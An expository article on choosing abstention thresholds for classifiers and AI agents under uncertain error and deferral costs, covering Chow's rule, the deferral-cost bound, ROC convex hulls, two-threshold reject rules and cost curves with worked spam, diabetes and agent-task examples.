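# Choosing abstention thresholds when the costs of errors and deferrals are uncertain

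## What must a reject rule know about costs?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Most classifiers label every case, but an abstaining classifier can withhold a label when the evidence is weak. Deferring means abstaining and passing the case to a person. A reject rule determines when a classifier abstains. The same kind of rule can determine when an AI agent, a program that takes actions such as paying invoices or editing files, acts alone and when it hands the task over.

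Work on reject rules goes back to 1950s research on character recognition, the machine reading of letters and digits. The standard rule sets a confidence threshold from the costs of an error and a deferral. The threshold changes with these costs, which people often know only roughly.

A spam filter illustrates how much a reject rule must know about costs. The filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the message is spam. It blocks messages that score above some threshold and leaves the rest in the inbox, where the owner can usually tell at a glance what they are. Leaving a message in the inbox is in effect a deferral, because the owner does the sorting, which takes a few seconds for each piece of spam.

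A spam filter's scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 90% of the messages scored 90% are spam. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) tested filters on 2,893 messages, of which 481, or 16.6%, were spam. A filter that gave every message a score of 16.6% would be perfectly calibrated on that collection but could not separate spam from legitimate mail. A reject rule therefore needs scores that are calibrated and that also separate easy cases from hard ones.

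Androutsopoulos and colleagues supposed that blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through. The filter should then block a message only when its probability of being spam exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If the filter merely flags suspicious mail, λ = 1 seems fair and the threshold is 50%. If it returns a blocked message to the sender with a request to post it again to a private address, a wrong block is a nuisance, so λ = 9 seems about right and the threshold rises to 90%. If it deletes what it blocks, λ = 999 and the threshold is 99.9%. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* reports that the same learning method made a steady positive contribution at λ = 1 and λ = 9 but was not viable at λ = 999.

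### Chow's rule

The general rule is named after C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1957 and 1970. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give the form that became standard, which rejects a case whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold t set by the relative costs of error and rejection. Raising t leads to more rejections and fewer errors. Hu (2011) points out in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* that Chow needed only one threshold because he assigned the same cost to every error and the same cost to every rejection. When the two kinds of error differ in cost, the rule needs two thresholds.

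They take only a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that a case belongs to the positive class (the patient is ill, the message is spam). A false positive costs a, a false negative costs b, a deferral costs d, and a correct label costs nothing. The expected costs of the three options are:

- label the case positive: (1 − p)a
- label it negative: pb
- defer: d

Deferring is cheaper than the positive label when d < (1 − p)a, that is, when p < 1 − d/a. It is cheaper than the negative label when d < pb, that is, when p > d/b. So the cheapest policy is to defer exactly when

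d/b < p < 1 − d/a,

to label the case positive above that interval, and to label it negative below.

If a false alarm in a screening test costs 10, a missed illness costs 50 and a visit to a specialist costs 2, the thresholds are 2/50 = 4% and 1 − 2/10 = 80%. Every patient whose probability of illness lies between them goes to the specialist. The thresholds are asymmetric because a missed illness costs five times as much as a false alarm. A 10% chance of illness is too high to clear the patient, but the test can raise the alarm with a 20% chance of being wrong.

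### When deferral costs too much

The interval can also be empty. It contains something only if d/b < 1 − d/a, which rearranges to

d < ab/(a + b).

If a deferral costs more than ab/(a + b), no case is worth deferring, however doubtful. The hardest case to label is the one where both labels have the same expected cost, (1 − p)a = pb, so that p = a/(a + b). Either label then costs ab/(a + b) on average, and every other case costs less if given the better label. In the screening example, the hardest case is a patient with a one-in-six chance of illness, whose expected cost is 500/60, or about 8.3. A specialist who charges 2 is worth consulting for this patient, but one who charges 9 is never worth consulting, even though 9 is less than the cost of a false alarm.

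In *On Abstaining Classifiers*, Friedel (2005) proves the bound, with ≤ in place of <, as a necessary condition for abstaining. The proof does not use the probabilities, so it holds even when the scores are badly calibrated. It counts cases in a validation set, a collection of labelled examples held back from training. Suppose the classifier abstains on n of these cases, of which a share s is positive. Abstaining costs dn, labelling them all positive would cost a(1 − s)n, and labelling them all negative would cost bsn. If abstaining is to be no worse than either, then d/a ≤ 1 − s and d/b ≤ s. Adding the two gives the bound, d/a + d/b ≤ 1. Friedel's proof is by contradiction but uses the same comparison.

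The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it concerns only costs. A classifier whose scores all lie near 0 or 1 may have nothing to defer even when the cost of deferral is low.

In the same year, *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) derived the same limit from the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate. The paper calls the limit the harmonic mean of the two error costs, but it is half of that, so when both errors cost the same, a deferral must cost less than half as much as an error. The derivation also covers deferrals whose cost depends on the true class. If deferring a positive case costs d₁ and deferring a negative one costs d₂, abstaining can be worthwhile only when d₁/b + d₂/a ≤ 1. A single deferral cost d suits referrals to a specialist who charges everyone the same fee, but it fits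 less well if waiting for an appointment harms sick patients more than healthy ones.

### From three costs to one ratio

Doubling a, b and d together changes neither threshold, because the rule contains only d/a and d/b. Friedel proves more generally that if one table of costs is a constant multiple of another, all reject rules rank in the same order under both. The costs can therefore be in euros, minutes or days of illness, as long as errors and deferrals share the same unit. Friedel also shows that subtracting the cost of a correct decision from the other costs of the same class doesn't change which rule has the lowest cost, so the rule needs no separate term for it.

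For an agent that either acts or defers, the costs reduce further. Let a right action cost nothing, and let the cost ratio R be the cost of one wrong action divided by the cost of one deferral. Count costs in deferrals. If the probability of error on a task is e, acting costs eR on average and deferring costs 1. The agent should act when

e < 1/R.

1/R is the break-even error rate, the error probability at which acting and deferring have the same expected cost. This is Chow's rule with a = b, except that an agent with many possible actions can be wrong more than half the time, so deferring can be worthwhile even when R is between 1 and 2. The same principle applies when errors differ in severity. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule as rejecting a case when its expected loss exceeds the cost of rejecting it, with either choice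 allowed when the two are equal.

| Cost ratio R | Break-even error rate | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If we know only that R lies between 10 and 1,000, the required confidence may be anywhere from 90% to 99.9%. That is a spread of about ten percentage points, but the highest failure rate at which the agent may still go ahead varies by a factor of a hundred, from one in ten to one in a thousand.

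Scoring rules for language models follow the same arithmetic, but the penalty they state for a mistake is not R. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3, but R is 4, because compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" scores one point less and a mistake scores four points less. In general, R is the penalty plus one, or 1/(1 − t). *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests penalties of 1, 3 and 4 (thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%), notes that the earlier preprint gives a penalty of 2 in its 75% example, where the formula gives 3. The spam filter's λ is also a penalty of this kind, measured from leaving the message alone, so λ = 9 for bouncing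 a message and λ = 999 for deleting it correspond to R = 10 and R = 1,000. The range in the table therefore occurs in ordinary spam filtering.

The discussion so far takes the error probability as given. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, observe that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A rule with one known threshold therefore needs scores that are accurate near that threshold and can tolerate errors elsewhere. But if uncertain costs mean the threshold could be anywhere between 90% and 99.9%, the scores must be accurate across that whole range. This is hard to check near 99.9%, where a sample of 10,000 cases contains only about ten errors.

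Scores often fall short of this. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that class probabilities are hard to estimate with deep neural networks, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. A language model's wording is an even worse substitute for accurate probabilities. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers that contained a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. The hedges carried some information about errors, but at R = 10, where the break-even error rate is 10%, neither kind of answer would on average be accurate enough to act on.

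### Ten thousand tasks

In an invented example, an agent receives 10,000 tasks, and its error probabilities are known exactly. Group A has 6,000 routine tasks with an error probability of 0.0005, group B has 2,000 tasks at 0.005, group C has 1,500 at 0.03, and group D has 500 at 0.2. Every wrong action has the same cost. Deferrals also have a single fixed cost, which includes the cost of any mistakes by the person who takes over.

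A threshold on error probability admits the groups in order, safest first, so it can produce only five results:

| Agent acts on | Expected errors | Deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 10,000 |
| A | 3 | 4,000 |
| A, B | 13 | 2,000 |
| A, B, C | 58 | 500 |
| everything | 158 | 0 |

Each row is an operating point, meaning the errors and deferrals that one threshold setting produces. The first steps down the table add few errors relative to the number of tasks they spare people, but later steps add many. Letting the agent handle group A spares people 6,000 tasks and adds three errors, while letting it handle group D spares them 500 more and adds a hundred errors.

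If the cost ratio R is known, the best choice can be calculated directly. At R = 100 the break-even error rate is 1%, so the agent should act on A and B. The total cost, in units of one deferral, is 13 × 100 + 2,000 = 3,300, compared with 4,300 for acting on A alone and 6,300 for acting on A, B and C. At R = 10 the agent should act on A, B and C, for a total of 1,080, and at R = 1,000 it should act on A alone, for a total of 7,000. The agent is equally competent in all three cases, but the number of tasks people should do themselves rises from 500 at R = 10 to 4,000 at R = 1,000.

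### Costs known later and costs never known

R is hard to set in practice. Friedel remarks that few applications have costs that are known with certainty, since many factors enter into them and different people rate the same factor differently. Needing only the ratio of the costs does not help much, because the ratio is what is hard to determine. Franc and colleagues point to cases where errors and rejections are measured in different physical units, so someone must first decide how many hours of a specialist's time equal one missed illness. The cost of deferring tends to be less certain than the cost of an error. Hu observes that the costs of errors may be known in an application, but those of rejections generally are not. This uncertainty matters because Pietraszek found in simulations that the cost assigned to abstaining had a large effect on how many cases the classifier left undecided.

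A developer who doesn't know the costs need not fix a threshold if users know them or can find them out. A company that builds a diagnostic classifier, for example, may not know what a referral costs at any particular hospital, but each hospital does or can learn it. The company can supply the scores and let each hospital choose its own threshold, keeping available every setting that could have the lowest cost for some hospital. The ROC convex hull identifies these settings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the same logic when it proposes stating the threshold t in the instructions. A model can adapt to a stated threshold, but without one, no single model is best in general except one that is always correct.

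Giving a buyer scores instead of decisions works only if the buyer can trust the scores as stated. Friedel describes an oracle that answers every question and begins to say how confident it is in each answer. Timid oracles understate their confidence and boastful ones exaggerate it, so people have to learn from experience which kind they are consulting. Similarly, a hospital that applies its own threshold to uncalibrated scores has to learn from experience whether they are too low or too high.

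Other costs stay unknown. Suppose an agent tidying a company's shared drive at night must decide whether to delete a folder. The damage from a wrong deletion depends on who would have needed the folder and when. Nobody knows that at the time, and perhaps nobody ever will. The agent must still either delete the folder or leave a note for the morning, and any threshold it follows implies a guess about R. Someone has to choose that threshold without learning later whether the guess was right. One method is minimax regret, which picks the threshold that, in the worst case, falls least short of the best choice in hindsight.

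In the 10,000-task example, a manager who will learn R on the first day of deployment can wait until then to decide which tasks the agent takes. If R is 100, the agent takes groups A and B. A manager who will only ever know that R lies between 10 and 1,000 can still decide most of the tasks, because group A's error probability is below the break-even rate throughout that range and group D's is above it. For the 3,500 tasks in groups B and C, the right choice depends on the value of R, which this manager will never learn.

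## Which operating points can be ruled out before the costs are known?

In the 10,000-task example, a manager who knows only that R lies between 10 and 1,000 can rule out two of the five operating points. Deferring every task is cheapest only if R is above 2,000 (group A's 6,000 tasks divided by its three expected errors). Letting the agent act on every task is cheapest only if R is below 5 (group D's 500 tasks divided by its 100 expected errors). Any of the other three points could be cheapest: acting on A alone if R is between 200 and 2,000, on A and B if it is between 33 and 200, and on A, B and C if it is between 5 and 33.

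For classifiers with two classes, the same elimination works on a graph called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The graph shows which settings would be optimal under some costs and which never could be, and it can include the settings of many classifiers at once.

### The ROC curve

A two-class classifier makes two kinds of error, so describing it at a given threshold takes two numbers. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases it labels positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases it labels positive. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis), with one point for each threshold.

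Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, gives a small medical example. He trained a neural network to diagnose diabetes from eight measurements, using the records of 768 women of Pima Indian heritage, 268 of whom had the disease. The network saw 80% of the records in training. Tortorella drew the ROC curve from half of the remainder and kept the other half for testing. His published rates fit a curve drawn from 26 diabetic and 50 healthy patients, which gives these counts:

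| Network's score | Diabetic | Healthy | Share diabetic | True-positive rate so far | False-positive rate so far | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.90 | 7 | 1 | 88% | 27% | 2% | 13.45 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 50% | 10% | 2.89 |
| 0.30–0.70 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 65% | 18% | 1.92 |
| 0.25–0.30 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 73% | 24% | 1.28 |
| 0.20–0.25 | 4 | 7 | 36% | 88% | 38% | 1.10 |
| 0.10–0.20 | 2 | 10 | 17% | 96% | 58% | 0.38 |
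| below 0.10 | 1 | 21 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.09 |

The threshold decreases down the table. At 0.90 the network raises the alarm for eight patients, seven of them correctly. At 0.70 it raises the alarm for ten more, which moves the point on the graph up by 6/26 and right by 4/50. The slope in the last column is the upward step divided by the rightward step.

A program draws the curve by sorting the cases from highest to lowest score, then moving one step up for each positive and one step right for each negative. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, add that the program should count all cases with the same score before it plots the next point. Otherwise, the curve looks better or worse depending on how the tied cases are ordered.

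The curve starts at (0, 0), where the classifier never predicts the positive class, and ends at (1, 1), where it always does. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner, (0, 1). Guessing at random gives points on the diagonal.

Each rate is calculated within one class, so the curve doesn't depend on how common the disease is. It doesn't depend on costs either. Both are used afterwards to set the slope of a line.

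### Equal-cost lines

Let π be the share of cases that are positive, and write x for the false-positive rate and y for the true-positive rate. As before, a false positive costs a and a false negative costs b. The classifier misses a share 1 − y of the positives and raises a false alarm for a share x of the negatives, so the average cost per case is

πb(1 − y) + (1 − π)ax.

Moving to the right by a small amount adds (1 − π)a times that amount to the cost, and moving up by a small amount saves πb times that amount. The two cancel along any line with slope

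m = (1 − π)a / (πb).

All points on such a line, which Provost and Fawcett call an iso-performance line, have the same expected cost. This cost equals πb(1 − (y − mx)), where y − mx is the height at which the line of slope m through (x, y) meets the vertical axis. The point with the lowest expected cost is therefore the one whose line meets the axis highest.

Suppose negatives are five times as common as positives. If both errors cost the same, lines of equal expected cost have a slope of 5, so a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate is acceptable only if it raises the true-positive rate by at least five points. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope falls to 1/5. Steep lines favour settings near the lower left of the graph, which raise few alarms, and flat lines favour settings near the upper right, which raise many.

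The slope depends on class frequencies as well as costs. Provost and Fawcett give the example of fraud detection, where the amount of fraud changes from month to month. If fraud becomes half as common, the slope roughly doubles, as it would if false alarms became twice as costly. They also describe a problem with 999 negatives for every positive, in which a rule that never raises the alarm is right 99.9% of the time. With equal error costs the slope is 999, so a classifier can beat that rule only if its curve starts out steeper than 999.

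### The convex hull

An operating point can sometimes be ruled out even when no other point is better on both false-positive and true-positive rates. Suppose three settings of a classifier, or three different classifiers, have false-positive and true-positive rates of 10% and 50% (cautious), 30% and 65% (middle), and 50% and 90% (liberal). The middle setting has a lower expected cost than the cautious one only if the slope m is below 0.75, because it gains 15 points of true-positive rate for 20 points of false-positive rate. It has a lower expected cost than the liberal one only if m is above 1.25. No slope satisfies both conditions, so the middle setting never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the error costs and class frequencies.

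On the graph, the middle setting lies below the straight line that joins the other two. Removing all such points leaves the ROC convex hull, the boundary a string would follow if stretched over all the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its straight edges meet at corners, and its slope falls from left to right. Tortorella's table lists the corners for the diabetes network, which is why its slopes fall from row to row.

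For any slope m of the equal-cost lines, a point below the hull costs more than the hull point directly above it, which has the same false-positive rate and a higher true-positive rate. If that hull point is not a corner, it lies on an edge between two corners. Cost changes at a constant rate along the edge, so at least one of those corners costs no more than the hull point. Therefore, for every m, some corner costs less than the original point.

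Provost and Fawcett prove the result by contradiction. A point with a lower expected cost than every point on the hull would have to lie above or below the hull. It can't lie above, because the hull encloses all points, and for any point below, some corner has an expected cost at least as low. They then show that the corner with the lowest expected cost is the one with an edge steeper than m on its left and an edge flatter than m on its right. If m equals the slope of an edge, both ends of that edge have the same expected cost.

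Their procedure has four steps:

1. Plot the false-positive and true-positive rates of every classifier, varying the threshold for those that produce scores.
2. Compute the convex hull of all the points.
3. For each set of costs and class frequencies of interest, compute the slope m, or the range of slopes.
4. Choose the corner whose line of slope m meets the vertical axis highest. A range of slopes selects a stretch of the hull.

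A company that tries hundreds of models can compute the hull before anybody knows the costs, and it needs to store only the models on the hull. It can immediately discard any new classifier that does not extend the hull.

Provost and Fawcett call the stored collection, together with the rule for choosing from it, a hybrid classifier. Once the costs and class frequencies are known, the hybrid switches to the corner with the lowest expected cost. They prove that it does at least as well as the best available classifier under any costs and class frequencies. The guarantee does not cover better classifiers that someone else might have built.

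The hybrid can also reach points between corners by choosing at random between the classifiers at the two ends of an edge. To get halfway between the cautious and the liberal setting, it uses one or the other with equal probability for each case. On average this gives a false-positive rate of 30% and a true-positive rate of 70%, which is five percentage points higher than the middle setting achieves at the same false-positive rate. In general, to reach a point a fraction w of the way along an edge from the left, the hybrid uses the right-hand classifier with probability w and the left-hand one otherwise.

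Mixing never lowers the expected cost below that of the better corner, but it is useful when a limit on false alarms falls between two corners. A clinic that can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 30% would detect only half its patients with the cautious setting, but 70% with the mixture. With the mixture, however, two patients with identical results may get different labels.

### From a range of costs to a stretch of the hull

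If the costs are uncertain, so is the slope. Provost and Fawcett work through a case in which negatives are five times as common as positives, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a miss costs between $200 and $250. The flattest line combines the cheapest false alarm with the most expensive miss:

5 × 10/250 = 1/5.

The steepest combines the most expensive false alarm with the cheapest miss:

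5 × 20/200 = 1/2.

In their example, a single classifier, labelled C, forms the whole part of the hull with slopes between 1/5 and 1/2. The team can therefore install C and discard the others without learning anything more about the costs. The only remaining choice is a small adjustment to C's threshold.

They contrast this with slopes from 1/2 to 3. With the same class frequencies, that range means a false alarm costs between 10% and 60% as much as a miss, compared with 4% to 10% for the dollar figures above. Classifiers A, C and E are each cheapest in part of the wider range, so a team that picks one in advance is guessing where the true costs lie.

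The number of thresholds that remain possible depends on the shape of the hull as well as the width of the cost range. On the diabetes hull, slopes from 0.4 to 1.05 all lead to the threshold 0.20, although the steepest is more than two and a half times the flattest. Slopes from 1 to 2 leave four possible thresholds, from 0.20 to 0.70, because several edges there have similar slopes. It is worth drawing the hull before paying for better cost estimates, because a better estimate would not change the decision if every slope in the range already leads to the same threshold.

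### Two tangent points for a classifier that can defer

A classifier that can defer has two thresholds, and each corresponds to a point on the ROC curve. The upper threshold's point is (x₁, y₁) and the lower threshold's point is (x₂, y₂). More cases score above the lower threshold, so its point lies further to the right.

Among the negatives, a share x₁ gets a false alarm and a share x₂ − x₁ is deferred. Among the positives, the classifier misses a share 1 − y₂ and defers a share y₂ − y₁. With a cost of d per deferral, the average cost per case is

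(1 − π)[ax₁ + d(x₂ − x₁)] + π[b(1 − y₂) + d(y₂ − y₁)].

Collecting the terms for each point gives

[(1 − π)(a − d)x₁ − πdy₁] + [(1 − π)dx₂ − π(b − d)y₂] + πb.

The first bracket contains only the upper threshold's point and the second only the lower threshold's, so each threshold can be optimised by itself. Each bracket has the same form as the cost of an ordinary two-class classifier, and each has its own equal-cost lines:

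- **Positive or defer:** slope (1 − π)(a − d) / (πd)
- **Negative or defer:** slope (1 − π)d / (π(b − d))

At the upper threshold, the choice is between raising the alarm and referring the patient to a specialist. Raising the alarm costs a − d more than referral for a healthy patient and d less for a sick one. At the lower threshold, the choice is between referring the patient and clearing them. Referral costs d more than clearing for a healthy patient and b − d less for a sick one. At both thresholds, the slope is the extra cost for a healthy patient divided by the saving for a sick one, multiplied by the ratio of healthy to sick patients.

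Sliding a line of each slope down until it touches the hull gives two tangent points, which are usually corners of the hull. Deferral makes sense only if the "positive or defer" line is at least as steep as the "negative or defer" line. Otherwise the upper threshold would be below the lower one. This condition is (a − d)(b − d) ≥ d², which simplifies to d ≤ ab/(a + b), the limit on deferral costs derived earlier. At the limit, both slopes equal the slope for a classifier that cannot defer, and the two tangent points merge into one.

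Suppose that for the diabetes network a false alarm costs 10, a missed case costs 50 and a referral costs 3. Suppose also that the clinic's patients are like the 76 in the table, of whom 50 are healthy and 26 have diabetes. The two slopes are then about 4.5 and 0.12. The steeper line touches the hull at the threshold 0.90 and the flatter one at 0.10. The network raises the alarm for patients who score above 0.90, clears those who score below 0.10 and refers everyone else.

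### Two arcs for a range of costs

When the costs are uncertain, each slope has a range, and each tangent point becomes an arc of the hull with one or more corners. The "positive or defer" slope doesn't depend on b, the cost of a missed illness, so a hospital that can't estimate that cost can still set its upper threshold. The "negative or defer" slope doesn't depend on a, the cost of a false alarm, so uncertainty about a doesn't affect the lower threshold.

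The deferral cost d appears in both slopes. As d rises, the steep line flattens and the flat line steepens, so the two points move closer together and the range of deferred cases shrinks from both ends. Uncertainty about d is therefore more disruptive than uncertainty about the other costs, and d also tends to be the cost people know least well.

Let the referral cost lie anywhere between 3 and 4.5 in the diabetes example, with the other costs as before. The steep slope then runs from 4.5 down to 2.35, an arc that contains two corners, with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.70. The flat slope runs from 0.12 to 0.19 and stays at the single corner with threshold 0.10. The clinic can therefore settle most of its decisions without knowing the exact fee:

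| Score | Patients | Decision for any fee from 3 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.90 | 8 | raise the alarm |
| 0.70–0.90 | 10 | depends on the fee |
| 0.10–0.70 | 36 | refer |
| below 0.10 | 22 | clear |

The ten patients with scores between 0.70 and 0.90 are contested cases, meaning that the right choice between acting and deferring depends on where the true cost lies in the range. If the fee could be anything from 1 to 5.5, the upper arc would contain four corners and the lower arc two. The decision would then be settled only for the 28 patients with scores between 0.10 and 0.30, who would be referred, and the other 48 would be contested.

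Treating each arc separately leaves eight possible pairs of thresholds over the wider range, each combining a corner from one arc with a corner from the other. But one fee determines both slopes, so only five of these pairs are ever cheapest as the fee rises from 1 to 5.5. Ruling out the other three requires tracking how the costs change together.

### Tortorella's test

Tortorella devised the method of two tangent lines for classifiers that can reject cases, and described it with gains and losses instead of costs. In his diabetes experiment, a correct "diabetic" earned up to 400 points and a correct "healthy" up to 200, errors lost points, and each rejection lost 12.5. In four of the seven combinations of gains and losses he tried, the two lines had their slopes in the wrong order, so the best policy was never to defer. These were the combinations in which correct answers earned a lot compared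 with what errors lost, so rejecting a case meant giving up a large likely gain.

The other three combinations kept the gains at 50 and 25 and doubled the losses from one to the next:

| Loss per miss / false alarm | Thresholds | Share deferred | Score with one threshold | Score with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 0.20, 0.25 | 17% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 200 / 100 | 0.10, 0.70 | 49% | −16.0 | −3.9 |
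| 400 / 200 | 0.10, 0.90 | 62% | −55.7 | −10.7 |

The scores in the last two columns are calculated from Tortorella's error rates on the test patients, with both classes weighted by their frequency in the full data. The comparison uses a single threshold of 0.20. His own figures also favour deferral (16.1 against 9.2 in the first row, for example), but they are not comparable because his scores without deferral weight the classes by frequency, while those with deferral weight them equally.

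Deferral helped in every row, and far more when the cost of errors was high. The test set had fewer than 80 patients, so the small gain in the first row could easily be due to chance. *A ROC-based Reject Rule for Dichotomizers* (Tortorella, 2005) reports that the rule was also effective with several kinds of classifier on several public data sets.

### Pietraszek's cost-based model

Pietraszek reached the same slopes by building an abstaining classifier out of two ordinary ones. The combination gives their shared label when they agree and abstains when they disagree. This works well when one classifier is strict and the other lenient, meaning that the lenient one labels positive every case the strict one does. Two thresholds on the same score always meet this condition.

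When a hull is drawn over many models, its two tangent points can fall on different models, and some cases may then be positive for the supposedly strict model and negative for the lenient one. The cost formula does not cover these cases. Pietraszek observed that they were typically few, but a team that combines hull points from different models should count them before relying on the formula.

If the cost of a deferral depends on the true class, with d₁ for positives and d₂ for negatives as before, the two slopes become

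(1 − π)(a − d₂) / (πd₁) and (1 − π)d₂ / (π(b − d₁)).

This extension covers Tortorella's system of gains. Pietraszek (2007), in *On the use of ROC analysis for the optimization of abstaining classifiers*, proves that adding the same amount to every outcome of a class leaves the best thresholds unchanged, so correct answers can be set to zero and the other outcomes expressed as costs. In the first row of Tortorella's table, referring a diabetic patient loses 12.5 and forgoes the 50 for a correct diagnosis, so d₁ is 62.5. By the same calculation, d₂ is 37.5, a is 75 and b is 150. The same rejection loss therefore gives two different deferral costs.

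Pietraszek tested the model on 15 public data sets from the UCI archive, a standard collection for machine-learning experiments. He used a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each feature of a case as independent evidence. For each data set he combined three ratios between the two error costs (0.5, 1 and 2) with four deferral costs, for a total of 180 runs. In each run he trained on half of the data and tested on the other half, swapped the halves, and repeated this five times with new random splits. He estimated the ROC curve from the training half only.

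In 152 of the 180 runs, the abstaining classifier had a significantly lower cost than the best classifier with a single threshold. Costs were on average about 15% higher than predicted from the ROC curve, and the share of abstentions was about 5% higher. Thresholds optimized on one sample therefore do somewhat worse on another, but in these experiments the loss was usually smaller than the gain from abstaining.

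The results for different deferral costs bear more directly on uncertain costs. When both errors cost 1, a deferral cost of 0.1 means R = 10 and a deferral cost of 0.2 means R = 5. Averaged over the 15 data sets, the share of deferred cases fell from 60% to 34% when R halved, but the data sets differed widely:

| Data set | Deferred at R = 10 | Deferred at R = 5 | Cost saved at R = 10 | Cost saved at R = 5 |
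|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 97% | 68% | 64% | 31% |
| colic | 96% | 27% | 44% | 15% |
| credit-a | 64% | 33% | 48% | 22% |
| mushroom | 23% | 3% | −8% | 22% |
| sick | 13% | 9% | 51% | 28% |

On the colic data, someone who knew only that R was 5 or 10 could not tell whether people should handle a quarter of the cases or nearly all of them. On the "sick" data, the same uncertainty would hardly matter. The mushroom data show a different problem. At R = 10, the rule that was optimal on the training half deferred 23% of the cases and had an 8% higher cost on the test half than a single threshold would have had.

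Because of this sensitivity, Pietraszek doubted that the cost-based model suits applications where someone would have to estimate the deferral cost. He proposed two alternatives, one that limits abstentions and one that limits errors.

### The same rule as Chow's, up to a point

Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005), in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*, use the slope of the ROC curve to connect Tortorella's method with a generalised form of Chow's rule. At any threshold, the slope equals the frequency of that score among positives divided by its frequency among negatives. Multiplying the slope by π/(1 − π) gives the odds that a case with that score is positive. These odds are (a − d)/d for the "positive or defer" line and d/(b − d) for the "negative or defer" line. The corresponding probabilities, 1 − d/a and d/b, are Chow's two thresholds.

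With perfectly calibrated scores and unlimited data, the two methods therefore make the same decisions. With real data they can differ, because Chow's rule treats the score as the true probability, while the ROC method uses the score only to rank the cases and estimates the probabilities from labelled examples. In the diabetes example with a referral fee of 3, Chow's rule raises the alarm when the probability of diabetes exceeds 70%, so it raises the alarm for the ten patients whose network scores are between 0.70 and 0.90. Only six of those ten (60%) had diabetes, so the ROC method refers them.

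Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, compared Chow's rule with the ROC method in experiments and found Chow's rule inappropriate when the estimated probabilities are unreliable. The ROC method's own estimates are unreliable when they are based on few examples. For instance, six out of ten is weak evidence that the true share is below 70%. A developer with well-calibrated scores and few labelled cases may do better with Chow's rule, while the ROC hull is safer when the scores are dubious and there are many labelled cases.

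### What the hull leaves open

If nothing is known about the costs, every corner of the hull remains a candidate. For the diabetes network, that means eight settings, including never raising the alarm and always raising it. Each has the lowest expected cost for some slope, so further study of the ROC curve cannot eliminate any of them. Narrowing the list requires information about costs and class frequencies, which the curve does not provide.

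Provost and Fawcett suggest that if this information is still missing when the system goes into use, operators can tune the hybrid with feedback from its actual performance. That works for fraud detection if the losses eventually show up in the accounts. It would not help the agent that has to decide at night whether to delete a folder, if nobody ever finds out how much harm the deletion did.

The graph also makes it hard to see how much more one corner would cost than another if the guess about costs were wrong, because it shows error rates directly but costs only as the slopes of lines that someone has to draw. Cost curves address this by turning each point of the ROC graph into a line that shows its cost. In the diabetes example, the hull narrows the choice for the ten contested patients to thresholds of 0.70 and 0.90, but the clinic still has to decide what a referral costs before it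 can choose between them.

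## How do cost curves show where deferring pays?

The clinic in the diabetes example must choose between upper thresholds of 0.90 and 0.70, when a referral could cost anything from 3 to 4.5. Plotting total cost against the referral fee, d, makes the choice easier. At a threshold of 0.90, the network raises one false alarm, misses one diabetic patient and refers 46 of the 76 patients, for a total cost of 60 + 46d. At 0.70, it raises five false alarms, misses one patient and refers 36, for a total of 100 + 36d. The two lines cross at d = 4. At a fee of 3, the higher threshold is cheaper by 10 (198 against 208), and at 4.5 the lower one is cheaper by 5 (262 against 267). The clinic therefore needs to know only whether the fee is above or below 4, and a wrong guess adds at most 10 to the total for the 76 patients, the cost of one false alarm.

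A cost curve plots expected cost against the unknown costs and marks the setting with the lowest expected cost at each value.

### From a point to a line

For classifiers that cannot defer, Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, combine the share of positives π, the cost a of a false positive and the cost b of a false negative into one number between 0 and 1:

q = πb / (πb + (1 − π)a).

The denominator is the average cost per case of getting every case wrong, and q is the fraction of that cost that comes from the positives. If both errors cost the same, q is the proportion of cases that are positive. q and the slope m of the equal-cost lines on the ROC graph determine each other, since q = 1/(1 + m).

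The horizontal axis of the plot is q. The vertical axis is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting everything wrong. For a classifier with false-positive rate x and true-positive rate y, this is

(1 − q)x + q(1 − y).

The result is a straight line whose height is the false-positive rate at the left edge, where only false alarms matter, and the miss rate at the right edge, where only misses matter. Anyone who knows a classifier's two error rates can therefore draw its line without knowing any costs.

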